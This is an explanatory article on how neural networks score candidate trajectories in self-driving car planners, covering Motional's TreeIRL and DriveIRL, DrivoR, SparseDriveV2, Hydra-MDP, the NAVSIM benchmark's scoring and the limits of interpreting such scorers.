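# Neural networks that score candidate trajectories for self-driving cars, and the limits of interpreting them

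## How a planner proposes trajectories and picks one

A self-driving car's perception software turns camera, radar and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. The planner works out where the car should go over the next few seconds, and the controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers call this car the ego vehicle to distinguish it from the other cars in the scene.

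The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a list of future positions of the ego vehicle, each with a time. A path is only a line on the road, so two trajectories can follow the same path even if one brakes and the other doesn't. A trajectory's horizon is the length of time it covers. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses trajectories of eight points, half a second apart, each with a position and a heading, so their horizon is four seconds.

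Many planners now choose a trajectory in two stages. A generator produces a set of possible trajectories for the current moment, called the candidate set. A neural network called the scorer, or the ranker at some companies, then gives each candidate a numerical score, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

### One planning cycle

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, describe a complete cycle in a planner that Motional, Hyundai's robotaxi company, tested on public roads in Las Vegas:

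1. Perception supplies the objects around the car, with their positions, speeds and sizes, along with the map and the route.
2. A network encodes this scene and predicts where the other road users will go over the next eight seconds.
3. The generator produces 100 candidate trajectories, each eight seconds long. It uses tree search, which means that it simulates many sequences of small speed changes and spends most of its effort on the sequences that turn out well.
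4. The scorer gives each candidate a number for how closely it resembles expert human driving.
5. The planner takes the candidate with the highest number, smooths it and passes it to the controller.

Then the cycle starts again with fresh data. Motional's engineers wanted at least ten cycles a second, so they ruled out any planner that needed more than 100 milliseconds. On a single processor thread, the chosen generator took about 10 milliseconds. The team dropped versions that ran a neural network throughout their simulated drives because they took between 570 and 910 milliseconds.

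When the planner runs ten times a second, the car drives only the first tenth of a second of each eight-second plan before the next plan replaces it. The rest of the plan still matters because it shows where the first moves lead.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, write the choice in step 5 as a formula:

τ* = arg max s(τ, o), taken over all τ in the candidate set

Here o stands for the sensor input, τ for a candidate and s for its score. "Arg max" returns the candidate with the highest score, not the score itself. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would leave the car's behaviour unchanged. Arg max always returns a candidate, so if all of them are bad, the car still gets the highest-scoring one unless another component intervenes. Some planners reverse the sign, so that lower values are better. In *End To End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*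 (Zeng, Suo and colleagues, 2019), the network assigned costs and the planner chose the trajectory with the lowest cost.

### Three candidates behind a stopped van

Suppose a van has stopped in its lane on a narrow two-way street. The ego vehicle is stationary ten metres behind it, and a car is approaching in the opposite lane. The generator produces three candidate trajectories, each covering the next four seconds. The scores in this example are invented.

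| Candidate | Motion over four seconds | Score while the other car approaches | Score once the road is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Stays where it is | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Creep forward | Moves at 1 m/s and ends 4 m further on | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Pass | Swings into the opposite lane, accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and ends 12 m further on | 0.22 | 0.78 |

While the other car approaches, waiting has the highest score, and the planner picks it again at every cycle. Once the road is clear, passing scores highest and the ego vehicle pulls out. The car lets oncoming traffic through first entirely because of these scores, since no programmer wrote a rule telling it to. Some of the scores are close, and a shift of 0.08 in one of them would have made the car creep forward.

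The passing candidate also shows why the horizon matters. It ends after four seconds, beside the van and in the wrong lane, so a sensible score has to reflect what is likely to happen next. With an eight-second horizon and a steady speed after the first four seconds, the same manoeuvre would end 36 metres further on, well past the van.

A scorer can only pick from the trajectories the generator supplies. Tomov and colleagues use candidates that all follow the centre of the lane and differ only in speed. Behind this van, all 100 would have the car wait or creep forward, even if passing were better.

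In *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch*, Chea (2026) describes riding in a Motional car that came up behind a badly parked truck on a narrow street. The car kept its distance, waited until the truck had gone and then drove on. A passenger can see that choice, but not the trajectories the planner rejected or how close they came to being chosen.

### From one predicted trajectory to many

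The Las Vegas planner received a list of objects that other software had already detected. This is a modular design, in which separate components handle perception, prediction and planning, and each passes its results to the next. An end-to-end planner is a single network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory. Both kinds of planner can generate and score candidates. The planner of Sun and colleagues, for example, is end-to-end and works directly from camera images.

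Early end-to-end planners predicted one trajectory and followed it. Li and colleagues point out that a single output can't show that several quite different actions may be reasonable, and that it leaves no alternatives to compare the chosen action with.

The van example illustrates the first weakness. Suppose half the human drivers in the training data waited and half passed, and the network learned to minimise its average squared distance from what they did. The output that minimises this error is the mean of the two. If the passing drivers were three metres to the left after four seconds, the mean position is six metres forward and one and a half metres to the left, partly in the oncoming lane and still behind the van. No driver in the data followed that trajectory. A planner with separate candidates can choose either to wait or to pass.

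Tomov and colleagues argue that splitting the work between a generator and a scorer also makes the engineering easier. The generator only has to cover the reasonable options and the scorer only has to tell good ones from bad, and each task is easier than producing the best trajectory from scratch with one network. Engineers can also replace one part at a time. Li and colleagues trained new scorers for two existing planners without altering the planners, and each scorer took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

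### Where the candidates come from

One source of candidate trajectories is a trajectory vocabulary, a list that engineers prepare in advance and reuse in every scene. They usually build it with an algorithm that groups similar trajectories from recorded human driving and keeps one representative of each group. These lists commonly hold several thousand trajectories. Most are useless at any given moment, such as a sharp left turn on a straight motorway, and the scorer has to rank those low.

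A longer list of candidate trajectories improves a planner's score, but slowly. Sun and colleagues varied the size of the list in Hydra-MDP, an established planner of this type, and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades planned trajectories by short simulations built from recorded drives. Increasing the list from 1,024 trajectories to 16,384 raised the planner's EPDMS, a score that combines compliance with traffic rules and driving quality, from 85.0 to 87.4. With 32,768 trajectories, training ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte processor.

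Their own planner avoids this by storing 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles separately, which combine into 262,144 trajectories. The scorer first rates the paths and speed profiles separately, discards most of them, and then rates only combinations of the rest.

The other source of candidates is a generator that produces a small set for each scene. DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser, the two planners for which Li and colleagues trained a scorer, produce 20 and eight candidates respectively. Both use neural networks as generators, but a generator can also be ordinary code. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Motional planner, DriveIRL, whose hand-written generator laid out 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, with accelerations ranging from hard braking to a moderate speed-up.

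A small set of candidate trajectories takes less computation to score, but the scorer can't pick the right manoeuvre if the set doesn't include it. Tomov and colleagues found that most of DriveIRL's candidates braked or accelerated too much for the scene, and that sometimes none were suitable, so they turned to tree search.

The two sources now score about the same on the benchmark. Sun and colleagues report an EPDMS of 90.1 for their huge vocabulary. Li and colleagues report 90.1 with DiffusionDrive's 20 candidates and 90.4 with MeanFuser's eight. The teams ran their tests separately, so I would not treat a difference of a few tenths as meaningful.

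Neither source guarantees that its candidates are safe to drive, so the safety of the chosen trajectory depends heavily on the scorer. On NAVSIM's training scenes, Li and colleagues found that 16.6 percent of DiffusionDrive's proposals and 8.4 percent of MeanFuser's failed the benchmark's collision test.

### Open loop and closed loop

Engineers run open-loop and closed-loop tests on planners. In an open-loop test, the planner computes a trajectory for a recorded moment, and the testers compare it with what the human driver did. The next moment also comes from the recording, whatever the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices affect the situations it faces next. Phan-Minh and colleagues place the ego vehicle at the start of a recorded scene. They then compute a trajectory, move the vehicle a fifth of a second along it, and move all other road users to their recorded positions,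 repeating these steps for ten seconds of simulated driving.

The difference matters because small errors add up. A planner that drifts slightly to one side starts its next cycle from a position that no human driver in the training data occupied, and may do worse from there. An open-loop test doesn't measure this effect because it returns the car to its recorded position each cycle. Motional presents closed-loop testing as a major advantage of nuPlan, its public dataset and simulator.

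Replaying recorded traffic is only partly a closed-loop test, since the other cars don't react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the human did, a replayed car may run into it from behind. Results can be quite different on real roads, where other drivers react. In nuPlan, Tomov and colleagues measured the same collision rate, 0.01, for TreeIRL, its tree search without the scorer, and DriveIRL. In Las Vegas, safety drivers took over because of unsafe behaviour once every 17.9 miles with TreeIRL, every 7.7 miles with the tree search alone, and every 1.4 miles with DriveIRL.

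Those figures call for caution because TreeIRL covered 268 miles and DriveIRL only 64, the two used different smoothing software, and many of the takeovers weren't needed to prevent a collision. The gap is still large, but TreeIRL and DriveIRL share a scorer design, so much of it probably comes from the candidates. The gap between TreeIRL and the bare tree search is better evidence of what the scorer contributes. One takeover every 18 miles is still far from the performance a car would need to drive without a human.

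### Motional's move from rules to a learned ranker

In 2022, Phan-Minh and colleagues at Motional wrote that developers of older planners tune the scoring function by hand, and that an improvement in one area often makes driving worse in another. They kept hand-written code for generating trajectories and filtering out unsafe ones, and replaced only the scoring function with one learned from more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas.

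By 2025 the company was presenting this as the direction for its whole system. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, a post by one of Motional's principal engineers, describes a network that encodes the scene, a generator, and an "ML Ranker" that rates the candidates for safety, comfort and likeness to human driving. The older system was a chain that ran from sensors through perception, tracking and prediction to a rule-based planner. Hu grants that the chain was modular, interpretable and orderly to debug, and lists four faults:

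- Each module passes on only the information that engineers selected, and discards context that might have helped.
- Small perception errors grow on their way to the planner.
- Rules conflict in unforeseen ways as their number rises, which makes the planner hard to debug and to extend to new places.
- Rules struggle to reproduce the intuitive judgement of human drivers.

Balajee Kannan, Motional's vice-president of autonomy, described to Tech Brew (2025) how a rule-based planner handles a left turn when traffic has backed up. A human driver might join the turning lane early, or carry on and turn later, but the planner tries to squeeze in at the same spot every time, he said.

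This is a company arguing for its own product, and Hu gives no measurements comparing the old planner with the new one. Some hand-tuned numbers also remain. The tree search in TreeIRL uses a written cost function, with a weight of 10 for collisions and 0.2 for acceleration, so rules still affect which candidates reach the ranker.

Motional has also been wary of going fully end-to-end. In *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models*, Major (2025), writing as the company's chief executive, objects that such systems give engineers too little insight into how they work internally. Six months later, the company nevertheless told Chea and other reporters that it was moving towards end-to-end motion planning. In December 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas without safety operators, at first in fewer than a dozen cars, according to CNA's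 *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. The report doesn't identify the planner in those cars, so the launch isn't evidence for any particular ranker.

In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a Motional post about the difficulty of understanding neural planners, Tomov (2026) asks the reader to imagine a car that brakes to a halt on a clear road. If the car scores candidate trajectories, it is always correct to say that it stopped because the stopping trajectory had the highest score. But that explains very little, because it leaves out how the network arrived at the ranking, what could change the ranking in a scene that looks the same to a passenger, and whether anyone could have checked beforehand that the top-ranked trajectory would be safe.

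## Inside the scoring network

Most recent trajectory scorers encode the scene, encode a candidate trajectory, combine the two encodings, and reduce the result to one or more numbers.

All four steps work on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies a vector by a grid of weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Engineers choose the length of the vectors and the number of layers. Training sets the weights, which determine what each number in a vector stands for, so most vectors inside a scorer have no name.

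### Encoding the scene

The scene encoder turns sensor data into a set of vectors called tokens. Li and colleagues' scorer gets its tokens from the planner it is attached to. DiffusionDrive encodes camera and lidar data into a short sequence of tokens with 256 numbers each, and MeanFuser encodes camera images into tokens with 128 numbers each. Training the scorer leaves the planner unchanged, so the scorer can use only the information that the planner's encoder kept. For example, if the encoder discarded the brake lights of a distant car, further training of the scorer can't recover them.

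The number of tokens matters too, because the scorer compares every candidate with every token. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, a four-camera end-to-end planner from the French car-parts maker Valeo. Its image network cuts each picture into about 4,000 patches and makes a token for each, or about 16,000 tokens per scene. To reduce that number, DrivoR adds 16 tokens per camera, called registers, which start as random noise. During training, the registers learn to collect what the planner needs from the patches, and only these 64 tokens go on to the later stages.

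Using 64 registers instead of all 16,000 tokens lowered DrivoR's result on PDMS, NAVSIM's original score, only from 90.2 to 90.0. Averaging neighbouring patches until 64 tokens remained gave 89.7, so the registers are only slightly better than a much cruder method.

Nobody assigned a meaning to the registers. Kirby and colleagues compared them and found that the front-camera registers differed widely from one another, while nearly all the rear-camera registers had become copies of a single vector. During training, the planner apparently learned little from the rear view that helped it on this benchmark.

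The scene encoder also accounts for most of the computing time. A complete pass through DrivoR took 110 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. The image network took 107 of those, and everything else, including generating and scoring 64 candidates, took 3.

### Encoding a candidate

Li and colleagues' scorer represents each candidate as a list of 24 numbers, made up of the x position, y position and heading at each of its eight points. In coordinates centred on the ego vehicle, the candidate in which it waits behind the stopped van is 24 zeros.

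A small two-layer network then turns the 24 numbers into a single vector, called the query. The query carries information about speed as well as position, because the points on a faster trajectory are further apart. The 24 numbers don't include the car's length or width, so the scorer has to learn from its training examples how much room the car needs on either side of those points.

### Cross-attention

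So far the query contains no information about the scene. Cross-attention adds this information differently for each candidate.

The network first computes two vectors from every scene token, a key and a value. It compares the candidate's query with each key by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The sum is large when the vectors are similar, and this sum is the match between the candidate and the token. The network then converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values:

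weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

result = Σᵢ (weight of token i) × vᵢ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the vectors. Dividing by √d keeps the matches from growing with d.

In a simplified scene with just three tokens, one has information about the oncoming car, one about the stopped van and one about an empty pavement. If the passing candidate's matches with these tokens are 2, 1 and 0 after division, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of the result comes from the token for the oncoming car. The waiting candidate has a different query and therefore different weights, perhaps with more on the van than on the oncoming car, so it gets a different summary of the same tokens. In a real network, the tokens rarely correspond to objects this neatly.

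The network adds the result to the query and passes the sum through another small network. This completes one layer of a transformer decoder. Li and colleagues use three layers, so the matches in the second and third can depend on information that earlier layers added to the query.

Each of DrivoR's four layers starts with self-attention. This is the same calculation, except that it compares the candidates' queries with one another instead of with the scene. A candidate's score can therefore depend on which other candidates are in the set. Testing such a scorer on one trajectory at a time may give different scores from those it produces in the car.

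### From a vector to a score

The decoder outputs a vector for each candidate. In the scorer of Li and colleagues, a final two-layer network reduces this vector to one number, the sub-score for one criterion.

The scorer consists of nine such networks, one for each criterion in EPDMS. Four of the criteria concern rules: avoiding collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The others are progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. The nine networks share no weights, so each encodes the candidate in its own way and has its own three decoder layers. In every planning cycle, they produce 180 numbers for DiffusionDrive's 20 candidates, and a fixed formula combines these into 20 scores.

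DrivoR shares more of this computation across criteria. One scoring decoder feeds six small output networks, one for each criterion. Kirby and colleagues also trained a version that predicted only the overall score, which reached a PDMS of 88.2, compared with 90.0 for the version with six sub-scores. They think the overall score is harder to learn because the network has to reproduce both the sub-scores and the formula that combines them.

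### Which parts have a human meaning

Earlier scorers combined the scene and the candidate differently, and more of their internal quantities had names. The table compares two of them, the Neural Motion Planner (2019) and Motional's DriveIRL (2022), with two scorers from 2026.

| Planner | Named quantities going in | Unnamed vectors in between | Named quantities coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Motion Planner | Lidar points and map features on a grid | Image-like features of the whole area | A cost for each place and time; separately, detected vehicles and their predicted paths |
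| DriveIRL | Six measurements of each candidate, such as time to collision | A vector for each measurement | Six partial scores, whose names fit only loosely |
| DrivoR | Camera images; positions and headings of each candidate | 64 scene tokens and a query for each candidate | Six sub-scores |
| SparseDriveV2 | Camera images; paths and speed profiles | Scene features and vectors for paths, speeds and trajectories | A score for each path and speed profile, then sub-scores for whole trajectories |

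### The Neural Motion Planner: a cost for every place and time

Zeng and colleagues, then at Uber's self-driving division, built the Neural Motion Planner to score the car's surroundings before evaluating any candidate trajectory. Its inputs are the last ten lidar scans and a detailed map. The planner covers about 70 metres ahead and behind and 40 metres to each side, divided into a grid of 704 by 400 squares, each 20 centimetres wide.

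The network fills in a cost for every square at seven moments, half a second apart, from the present to three seconds ahead. This stack of seven grids is called a cost volume, and it holds nearly two million numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The cost of a trajectory is the sum of the numbers at the squares it passes through:

cost(τ) = Σₜ cₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Rating a candidate therefore takes only seven look-ups and an addition. The time dimension lets the network rate the same place differently at different moments. When the self-driving car is behind the stopped van, a square in the opposite lane might score well one second from now but badly at three seconds, when the oncoming car will be there.

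Every number in the cost volume belongs to a known place and time, so engineers can draw the costs as a map and see which areas the planner will avoid. But a cost of 300 has no unit, and the map doesn't show whether it reflects a likely collision, a solid lane line or something that merely correlated with bad trajectories in the training data.

Adding up separate costs also limits what the planner can represent. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and every square on both routes has a cost of 2. A trajectory that starts on the left and swerves to the right halfway has the same total cost as one that stays on its side, because the sum does not depend on how the points connect. Zeng and colleagues avoid the worst cases by generating only smooth curves that a car can physically drive. Phan-Minh and colleagues later cited DriveIRL's freedom from additive costs as an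 advantage.

The Neural Motion Planner also outputs the vehicles it has detected and their predicted movements. The paper calls these outputs interpretable, and they are easy to read, but the costs aren't calculated from them. Separate branches produce the detections and the costs from the same unnamed features, so the planner could correctly detect a car and still give the space it occupies a low cost.

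The paper's experiments suggest that the link between the two branches is weak. Without a training penalty for breaking traffic rules, 1.42 percent of plans collided within three seconds when the network learned only to plan, and 1.40 percent did when it also learned to detect vehicles and predict their motion. This extra training did reduce the share of plans that crossed a solid yellow line, from 3.85 to 3.26 percent. Adding the penalty reduced collisions much more, to 0.78 percent.

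### DriveIRL: six measurements of each candidate

DriveIRL starts from a list of detected objects, a map and a route. For each candidate trajectory, ordinary code first calculates six features:

- the time to collision at six points along the trajectory, capped at four seconds
- the distance to the vehicle ahead, with its speed and the difference in speed
- the highest jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes
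- the highest sideways acceleration
- the candidate joined to the car's movements over the past second
- the speed compared with the speed limit

The stopped van shows why the first two features are both needed. The candidate that creeps forward at 1 m/s starts ten metres from the van and ends six metres from it, so the time to collision falls from ten seconds to six. Both values are above the four-second cap, so the first feature is the same as for a car that waits. Only the second feature, which Phan-Minh and colleagues added for this kind of slow approach, shows that the gap is closing.

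Some features depend on where other road users will be, which DriveIRL also predicts using written rules. It assumes that pedestrians keep their current speed and direction, and it predicts the motion of most cars with a standard formula for how drivers follow the vehicle in front. If these predictions are wrong, the features will be too, and the network has no camera image or lidar scan to correct them with.

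After that the network takes over. A small network reads each feature as a sequence and turns it into a vector, and self-attention then lets the six vectors influence one another. The network reduces each vector to a number yᵢ between −1 and 1, and adds these up using learned weights wᵢ:

r(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

After self-attention, the names of the score's six parts no longer quite describe what each part measures. The number for time to collision, for example, also depends on jerk, the speed limit and everything else. An engineer who finds that this number lowered a candidate's score therefore can't conclude that the candidate came too close to another vehicle.

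Phan-Minh and colleagues also tried a version that was easier to interpret, in which each of the six partial scores depended only on its own feature. It had 18 collisions in a thousand replayed scenes, compared with one for the version with self-attention. The exact ratio means little with so few collisions, but the scores for safety, comfort and progress were worse too. This makes sense because a short distance to the car ahead is harmless at walking pace but dangerous at 50 km/h.

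DriveIRL's scorer has about 88,700 weights, while DrivoR has around 40 million in total. The scorer can be this small because other software has already done the perception and the code has already picked out six relevant features. As a result, it can't respond to anything those features leave out, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone.

### DrivoR: keeping the generator and the scorer apart

DrivoR generates its 64 candidates with one decoder and scores them with another. The first decoder produces a vector for each candidate, and a small network converts this vector into positions and headings. The vector contains more than the trajectory, including some information about how the first decoder produced it. Scoring that vector directly would be the simplest design.

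Kirby and colleagues pass only the finished trajectory to the scorer, which encodes it from scratch. The scorer therefore has to rate what the car would do without the generator's extra information.

DrivoR also separates the generator from the scorer during training. Training normally works backwards from an error and adjusts every weight that contributed to it. In DrivoR, errors in the scores adjust the weights of the scorer and the image network, but not those of the generator. Otherwise, the mistakes of a scorer that was still learning would shape the generator's proposals.

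In their tests, a single decoder for both generating and scoring trajectories reached a PDMS of 84.7. Using two decoders raised this to 86.8, and adding the fresh encoding and the block on training raised it to 90.0. Those last two measures were added together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The generator placed most of its attention weight on the front camera, even for left turns, while the scorer placed more on the side and rear cameras when a trajectory turned sharply or risked a collision. This doesn't show how far attention weights explain a score.

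Although the scorer is separate from the generator, it isn't an independent check, because both receive the same 64 scene tokens. If these tokens contain no information about a cyclist, the generator may propose a trajectory through the cyclist, and the scorer will have no basis for lowering that trajectory's score.

### SparseDriveV2: scoring a quarter of a million trajectories

DrivoR can score all its candidates in full because there are only 64. SparseDriveV2, the planner of Sun and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 262,144 trajectories. When the team trained an older planner, Hydra-MDP, it took 9.5 gigabytes of memory with 1,024 trajectories and 38.9 gigabytes with 16,384, or about 1.9 megabytes for each additional trajectory. At that rate, 262,144 trajectories would take roughly 500 gigabytes, more than ten times what the team's processors had.

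SparseDriveV2 avoids this by keeping separate lists of paths and speed profiles. A path is a series of points one metre apart, up to 50 metres long. A speed profile is a list of eight average speeds, one for each half-second. To combine them, the planner calculates how far the car has travelled after each half-second and finds the point at that distance along the path. For example, speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s put the car 0.5, 1.5 and 3 metres along the path after the first three half-seconds.

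The number of combinations somewhat overstates the variety, since a speed profile of all zeros gives the same stationary trajectory on every path.

The scoring then goes through three rounds:

1. The network scores all 1,024 paths and all 256 speed profiles separately, and keeps the best 128 paths and 64 profiles.
2. A second layer scores the remaining paths and profiles again and keeps 20 of each.
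3. The planner combines these into 400 trajectories, and the network predicts sub-scores for each one.

That makes 1,872 scoring operations, about 140 times fewer than scoring every trajectory once would require. For the EPDMS tests, the team kept only ten speed profiles in the second round, which left 200 trajectories.

Scoring paths and speeds separately ignores how they interact. A sharp bend and a speed of 50 km/h may each be fine alone, but not together. In the third round, the network therefore adds the vector for the path to the vector for the speed profile and uses the sum to gather information from the scene again. With ordinary cross-attention for the paths, this step raised EPDMS from 87.7 to 89.9.

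Replacing cross-attention for the paths with deformable aggregation gave the same improvement. This method picks out the scene features that lie along a path instead of comparing the path with every part of the scene. Using both changes gave 90.1, so either one alone brings most of the benefit.

The early rounds save computation by discarding options that Sun and colleagues consider implausible, such as high speeds in heavy traffic or turns on a straight road. But these rounds rate paths and speeds by how closely they resemble what the human driver did, and the network predicts collisions only for the trajectories in the third round. If drivers in similar scenes rarely swerved, the early rounds may discard a swerving path even when it is the only one that would avoid a crash.

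## What the scorer is trained to predict

DriveIRL and DrivoR both score candidate trajectories. A high score from DriveIRL means that an expert driver would probably have driven this way, while one from DrivoR means that a simulator would probably rate the trajectory highly. The meanings differ because the two models are trained with different losses, where a loss is the measure of error that training reduces.

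Scorers learn from recorded human driving, from a simulator's marks, or from both.

### Ranking the human driver's trajectory first

Nobody can say what the correct cost is for one small square of road two seconds from now, so Zeng and colleagues had no correct answers for the Neural Motion Planner's cost volume. They did know where the human had driven. For each recorded scene they drew a set of random trajectories and trained the network to give the human's trajectory a lower cost than any of them:

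loss = maxᵢ Σₜ [ĉₜ − cᵢₜ + dᵢₜ + γᵢₜ]₊

Here ĉₜ is the cost at the human's position at time t, cᵢₜ is the cost at the position of random trajectory i, and dᵢₜ is the distance between the two positions. The last term, γᵢₜ, is a fixed penalty that applies if the random trajectory is breaking a traffic rule at time t, for example by hitting a vehicle or setting off at a red light. The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero, and "max" selects the random trajectory with the largest total.

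Suppose the human's square has a cost of 10 and a square three metres away has a cost of 12. The bracket gives 10 − 12 + 3 = 1, so the loss reaches zero only when the gap between the costs grows to 3. If another car occupies the second square and the penalty is 5, the gap has to reach 8. The required gap is called the margin, and this type of loss is called a max-margin loss.

A low cost therefore means that the place is close to where a human drove in similar scenes and that being there broke none of the listed rules. The loss also counts safe alternatives as bad examples. If the human waited behind the stopped van, a safe pass must have a higher cost than waiting, and the further the pass goes, the higher its cost must be.

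How closely a plan matches the human's trajectory is a poor measure of its safety. Zeng and colleagues compared their Neural Motion Planner with a network trained to copy the human's trajectory directly. After three seconds, the copying network's plans were on average 1.92 metres from the human's position, while the Neural Motion Planner's were 2.35 metres away. But 1.72 percent of the copying network's plans had collided with another vehicle by then, compared with 0.78 percent of the Neural Motion Planner's. A third network received only the car's own past movements, yet its plans were on average 2.03 metres from the human's position, because most of a trajectory follows from how the car is already moving. A difference of half a metre can still determine whether the car collides.

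### Turning human choices into probabilities

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert driver is maximising an unknown reward, and works backwards from the driver's choices to that reward. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained DriveIRL with the maximum-entropy version, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(τ) = exp r(τ) / Σ exp r(τ′)

The scorer outputs the reward r(τ), and the sum covers all candidates in the scene. The loss is −log P(τ*), where τ* is the expert's trajectory, so training raises the reward of τ* relative to the rewards of the other candidates.

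In the van scene, suppose the scorer gives waiting a reward of 2, creeping forward 1 and passing −1. The rounded probabilities are then 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the expert waited, the loss is 0.35. If the expert crept forward, the loss is 1.35, and training changes the weights more.

Nearly 90 percent of DriveIRL's training scenarios involved driving straight, and the network soon gets such scenes right. To keep them from dominating training, the team multiplied each loss by (1 − P)², a method called focal loss. In the example, this reduces the two losses to 0.03 and 0.74, so the scene the scorer got wrong now counts about 24 times as much as the other, instead of four times.

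Only differences between rewards are meaningful. A trajectory whose reward is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the two values are. The probabilities also depend on the candidate set. They add up to one even if every candidate ends in a crash, so a probability of 0.9 doesn't mean a trajectory is acceptable.

The score also can't reflect choices that are missing from the training recordings. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted good car-following, so they removed scenarios in which the driver changed lanes or moved far out of the lane. The remaining recordings contain few examples, if any, of drivers pulling out around a stopped van. DriveIRL's score was also never meant to measure safety, because a hand-written rule filter had already removed unsafe candidates. The network only had to learn what is hard to write down as rules, such as how much space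 to leave.

### How NAVSIM marks a trajectory

A recording of a scene contains only the trajectory the human drove, with no scores for the alternatives. Engineers can use a simulator to score as many of those alternatives as they want.

The benchmark's original paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), describes the procedure. The planner produces a four-second trajectory from one recorded moment and receives no further information. A standard controller steers a simple model of the car along that trajectory in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This produces a sequence of 41 states, according to *FlowR2A* (2026). Written rules then check these states against the map and the true positions of everything nearby.

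The original score, PDMS, combines five results:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

C stands for comfort, meaning that acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits. The extended score, EPDMS, has nine terms:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

*SafeDrive* (2026) lists the values that each term can take, while *MORE* (2026) and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explain what the terms measure.

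| Term | Possible values | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collisions | 0, ½, 1 | A collision for which the ego vehicle is responsible: 0 for hitting a road user, ½ for a static object |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0, 1 | Any part of the car leaves the drivable area |
| DDC, driving direction compliance | 0, ½, 1 | Driving against the direction of traffic |
| TLC, traffic light compliance | 0, 1 | Running a red light |
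| EP, ego progress | 0 to 1 | Covering less of the route than a reference planner, PDM-Closed, could cover safely |
| TTC, time to collision | 0, 1 | At some moment the car is too close in time to a collision, assuming that it keeps its speed and heading |
| LK, lane keeping | 0, 1 | Driving too far from the lane's centre line for too long (not checked at junctions) |
| HC, history comfort | 0, 1 | Harsh acceleration or jerk, including where the plan joins the car's past movement |
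| EC, extended comfort | 0, 1 | A plan whose acceleration or jerk differs sharply from that of the previous plan |

The first four terms multiply the rest, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The other five form a weighted average. Kirby and colleagues write that these five terms allow compromise, for example between comfort and progress.

According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), EPDMS also makes an exception when the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, and counts that term as 1. A planner that crosses into the opposite lane to get around a van is therefore not penalized for it if the human did the same. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately lists results from before and after a correction to this exception, so EPDMS figures from different papers may not be comparable.

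### Hydra-MDP: one prediction for each rule

The simulator can't run in the car in this form, because it needs the true positions of other road users and their movements over the next four seconds. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to predict the simulator's scores from camera images and lidar. The resulting planner won that year's NAVSIM challenge.

The team first took 700,000 trajectories from nuPlan and grouped them into a vocabulary of 8,192. They then simulated every one of these trajectories in every training scene and stored the result for each rule. With about 103,000 training scenes, that makes some 840 million short simulations. Finally, they gave the network a separate output, or head, for each rule and trained it with this loss:

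loss = −Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Here y is the simulator's label and s is the network's prediction, and the sum covers all trajectories and rules. For a pass-or-fail rule, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share of cases that pass. If the network can't tell 100 training cases apart and four of them end in a collision, its best output for all 100 is 0.96. A high sub-score therefore means the simulator would probably pass the trajectory on that rule.

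Hydra-MDP also has a head that learns from human driving. Its target gives every trajectory in the vocabulary a share of the probability, which falls with the squared distance from the human's trajectory. To choose a trajectory, the planner combines the heads:

score = w₁ log S_im + w₂ log S_NC + w₃ log S_DAC + w₄ log(5 S_TTC + 2 S_C + 5 S_EP)

S_im is the imitation score, and the other S values are predictions for the terms in PDMS. The team searched for the weights that worked best, which were typically 0.01 to 0.1 for imitation, 0.1 to 1 for collisions and for the drivable area, and 1 to 10 for the last group.

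The team tested several training targets with the same perception network and vocabulary size:

| What the scorer learns | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Likeness to the human only | 80.9 |
| The overall PDMS as one number | 80.2 |
| A separate prediction for each rule, without progress | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights | 85.7 |
| The same, with progress added | 86.5 |

Predicting the final PDMS directly gave slightly worse results than imitation alone. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the irregular distribution of PDMS values. DrivoR's single-output version had a similar result, which supports predicting the terms separately. The tuned weights helped mostly by keeping the car on the road, raising the drivable-area term from 91.7 to 96.1.

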